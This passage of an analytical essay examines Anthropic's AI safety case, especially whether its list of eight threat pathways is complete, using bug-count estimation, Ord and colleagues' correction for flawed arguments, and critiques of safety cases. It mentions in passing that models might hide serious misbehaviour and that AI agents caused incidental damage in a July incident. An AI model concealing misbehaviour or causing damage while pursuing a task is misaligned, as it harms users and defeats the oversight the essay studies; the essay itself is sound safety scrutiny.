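The second term in Anthropic's sum, harm through pathways it had not listed, involves the hardest kind of absence claim. The company's seventh claim is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight listed pathways cover nearly all of the risk. The company supports this mainly by saying that its staff thought carefully and could not come up with other important pathways. In March, METR had accepted a similar claim about the same eight pathways and found no significant problem with the reasoning.

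Mowshowitz disagreed. Anthropic wrote the list and then prepared a defence against each item, so the success of those defences is a poor guide to how it would cope with a threat it had not foreseen. Machine-learning researchers avoid the same problem by testing a model on questions held back from its training data. If Anthropic's existing defences had dealt with eight threats listed by someone else, that would be better evidence of how they would handle a ninth.

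Mowshowitz also argued that the pathways require a model that intends to do harm, whereas most of the damage in the Hugging Face affair was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Anthropic's description of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in its February report, but excluded honest mistakes in the August version. Anthropic could reply that it was listing routes to catastrophe, and that none of these incidents came close to one. That is true so far, but its list would be more convincing if Anthropic had also foreseen the smaller failures in July.

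Software engineers sometimes estimate how many bugs they have missed by asking two people to search separately and comparing the results. The same method could be used for lists of pathways to catastrophe. Suppose one team lists eight pathways, another independently lists ten, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found five of the first team's eight, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all pathways, there are 16. The two teams have listed 13 of them, so about three are missing. The estimate is too low if some pathways are hard for everyone to imagine, the same problem Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. It also counts pathways without weighing them, so the three missing ones could carry most of the risk. Still, a developer who published such a comparison would support the seventh claim with a reason outsiders could check.

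Lists work better for some dangers than for others. Mowshowitz was more willing to accept a list for biological weapons, because anyone making one must complete a fairly fixed series of difficult steps. A general-purpose model with access to a company's computers could cause harm without following any such series. Aviation and nuclear engineers have missed hazards too, even though they study machines with few functions, and they learned of many of them from accidents that were terrible but limited.

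### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for mistakes that nobody has found. A calculation that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million gives the probability only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

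Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The result is:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

The calculated risk is one in a million, but the true risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation hardly helps, because even if it produced one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

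One of their examples was Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Checking the designers' arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because they had left that reaction out of their calculations.

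Bishop and colleagues had a similar idea about reliability claims, but they assumed the worst if the expert was wrong. Ord and co-authors used a realistic estimate instead, since a flawed argument for safety does not make a disaster certain. Both the 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses, and anyone can make a risk look large by guessing high, but looking at how earlier arguments of the same kind turned out can improve the guesses. Anthropic's February report contained four ratings, and within six months the company had revised one because of something it had not considered. Four ratings are too few for a reliable estimate, but they make 1% look optimistic. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the total risk in the example rises to about 101 in a million.

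This also supports Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating while standing by its arguments. The July incidents were evidence about how often such arguments are wrong, so it was right for them to affect the overall risk estimate even if they didn't change the arguments themselves.

A developer can reduce the second part of the sum by adding a separate argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed only once in 10,000 times. If either argument is enough to show that the risk is one in a million, the total falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. Many of Anthropic's claims are not independent, because they all assume that models cannot hide serious misbehaviour and would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

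Even without hidden flaws, the ranges can be very wide. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated how often a well-resourced group might cause a catastrophe with a new type of biological weapon. It put the chance that a given group would try at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% a decade. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz thought several of the figures were too low, particularly for accidents. A range that wide can still help show which step matters most, but a regulator could hardly use it to decide whether a model's risk was below a limit.

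### Safety cases and their critics

Advocates of safety cases would accept many of these criticisms and still want the documents. Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should have to explain why their systems are safe enough, as companies in aviation and nuclear power do. A fixed list of required tests soon goes out of date in such a fast-changing field, whereas a safety case can use the best evidence available at the time. It also lets critics see which claims to examine. Mowshowitz could object to the claim about unlisted pathways because Anthropic had written it down and given it a number.

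Safety researchers at the University of York, who helped develop the methods that older industries use, have criticised AI safety cases for borrowing the format without enough of the practice behind it. In established practice, engineers look for hazards systematically from the design stage and keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use. They also examine the whole system, including the people who operate it. The filter gap supports this criticism, because the model and its filters were fine and the failure was in how the company had connected them to its contractors.

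Older industries have also produced bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since the type had been flying for more than 30 years. A developer that has already trained a model and wants to sell it has a similar reason to assume from the start that the model is safe.

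Barnett and Thiergart drew a stricter conclusion in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to end in disaster. They listed the assumptions that a developer must make before using test results as evidence of safety. One is that the developer has considered all the important threats, which is Anthropic's seventh claim. They thought that nobody could yet justify many of these assumptions well, so claiming safety based on them takes unreasonable confidence. They therefore argued that regulators should halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions, as well as when tests reveal a danger.

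Their diagnosis fits the events of 2026 well. METR accepted the list of pathways in March, but by August the company that wrote it was less confident. Whether development should stop depends on who should bear the burden of proof and how much justification is enough. Regulators could ask for a list from independent experts, regular checks for hidden faults, and a record of how often earlier lists had failed. A developer could supply all three, though regulators might still refuse approval if the record was poor.

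Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, has called for developers to publish their evidence first and have outsiders verify it later. Waiting until someone can verify everything would leave the public with nothing, and even unverified reports can be useful. Readers can compare one report with the next, as they did when Anthropic changed its February rating, and a company that publishes a false statement takes a legal and commercial risk. But publication does not replace verification, because Anthropic chose what to include, and its most informative evidence about automated research stayed private. It also rewrote two of its own thresholds before the August report. The threshold for new types of weapon used to apply to models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies to models that can replace scarce human experts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic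 thought its models might already provide significant help but did not meet the new definition. There may be good reasons for the change, but drug companies have to agree on the margin before they see the trial results.

The trust that oversees Anthropic's mission can demand an outside audit of these reports, but it had not done so when the August report appeared. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that looks for its failures and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither.
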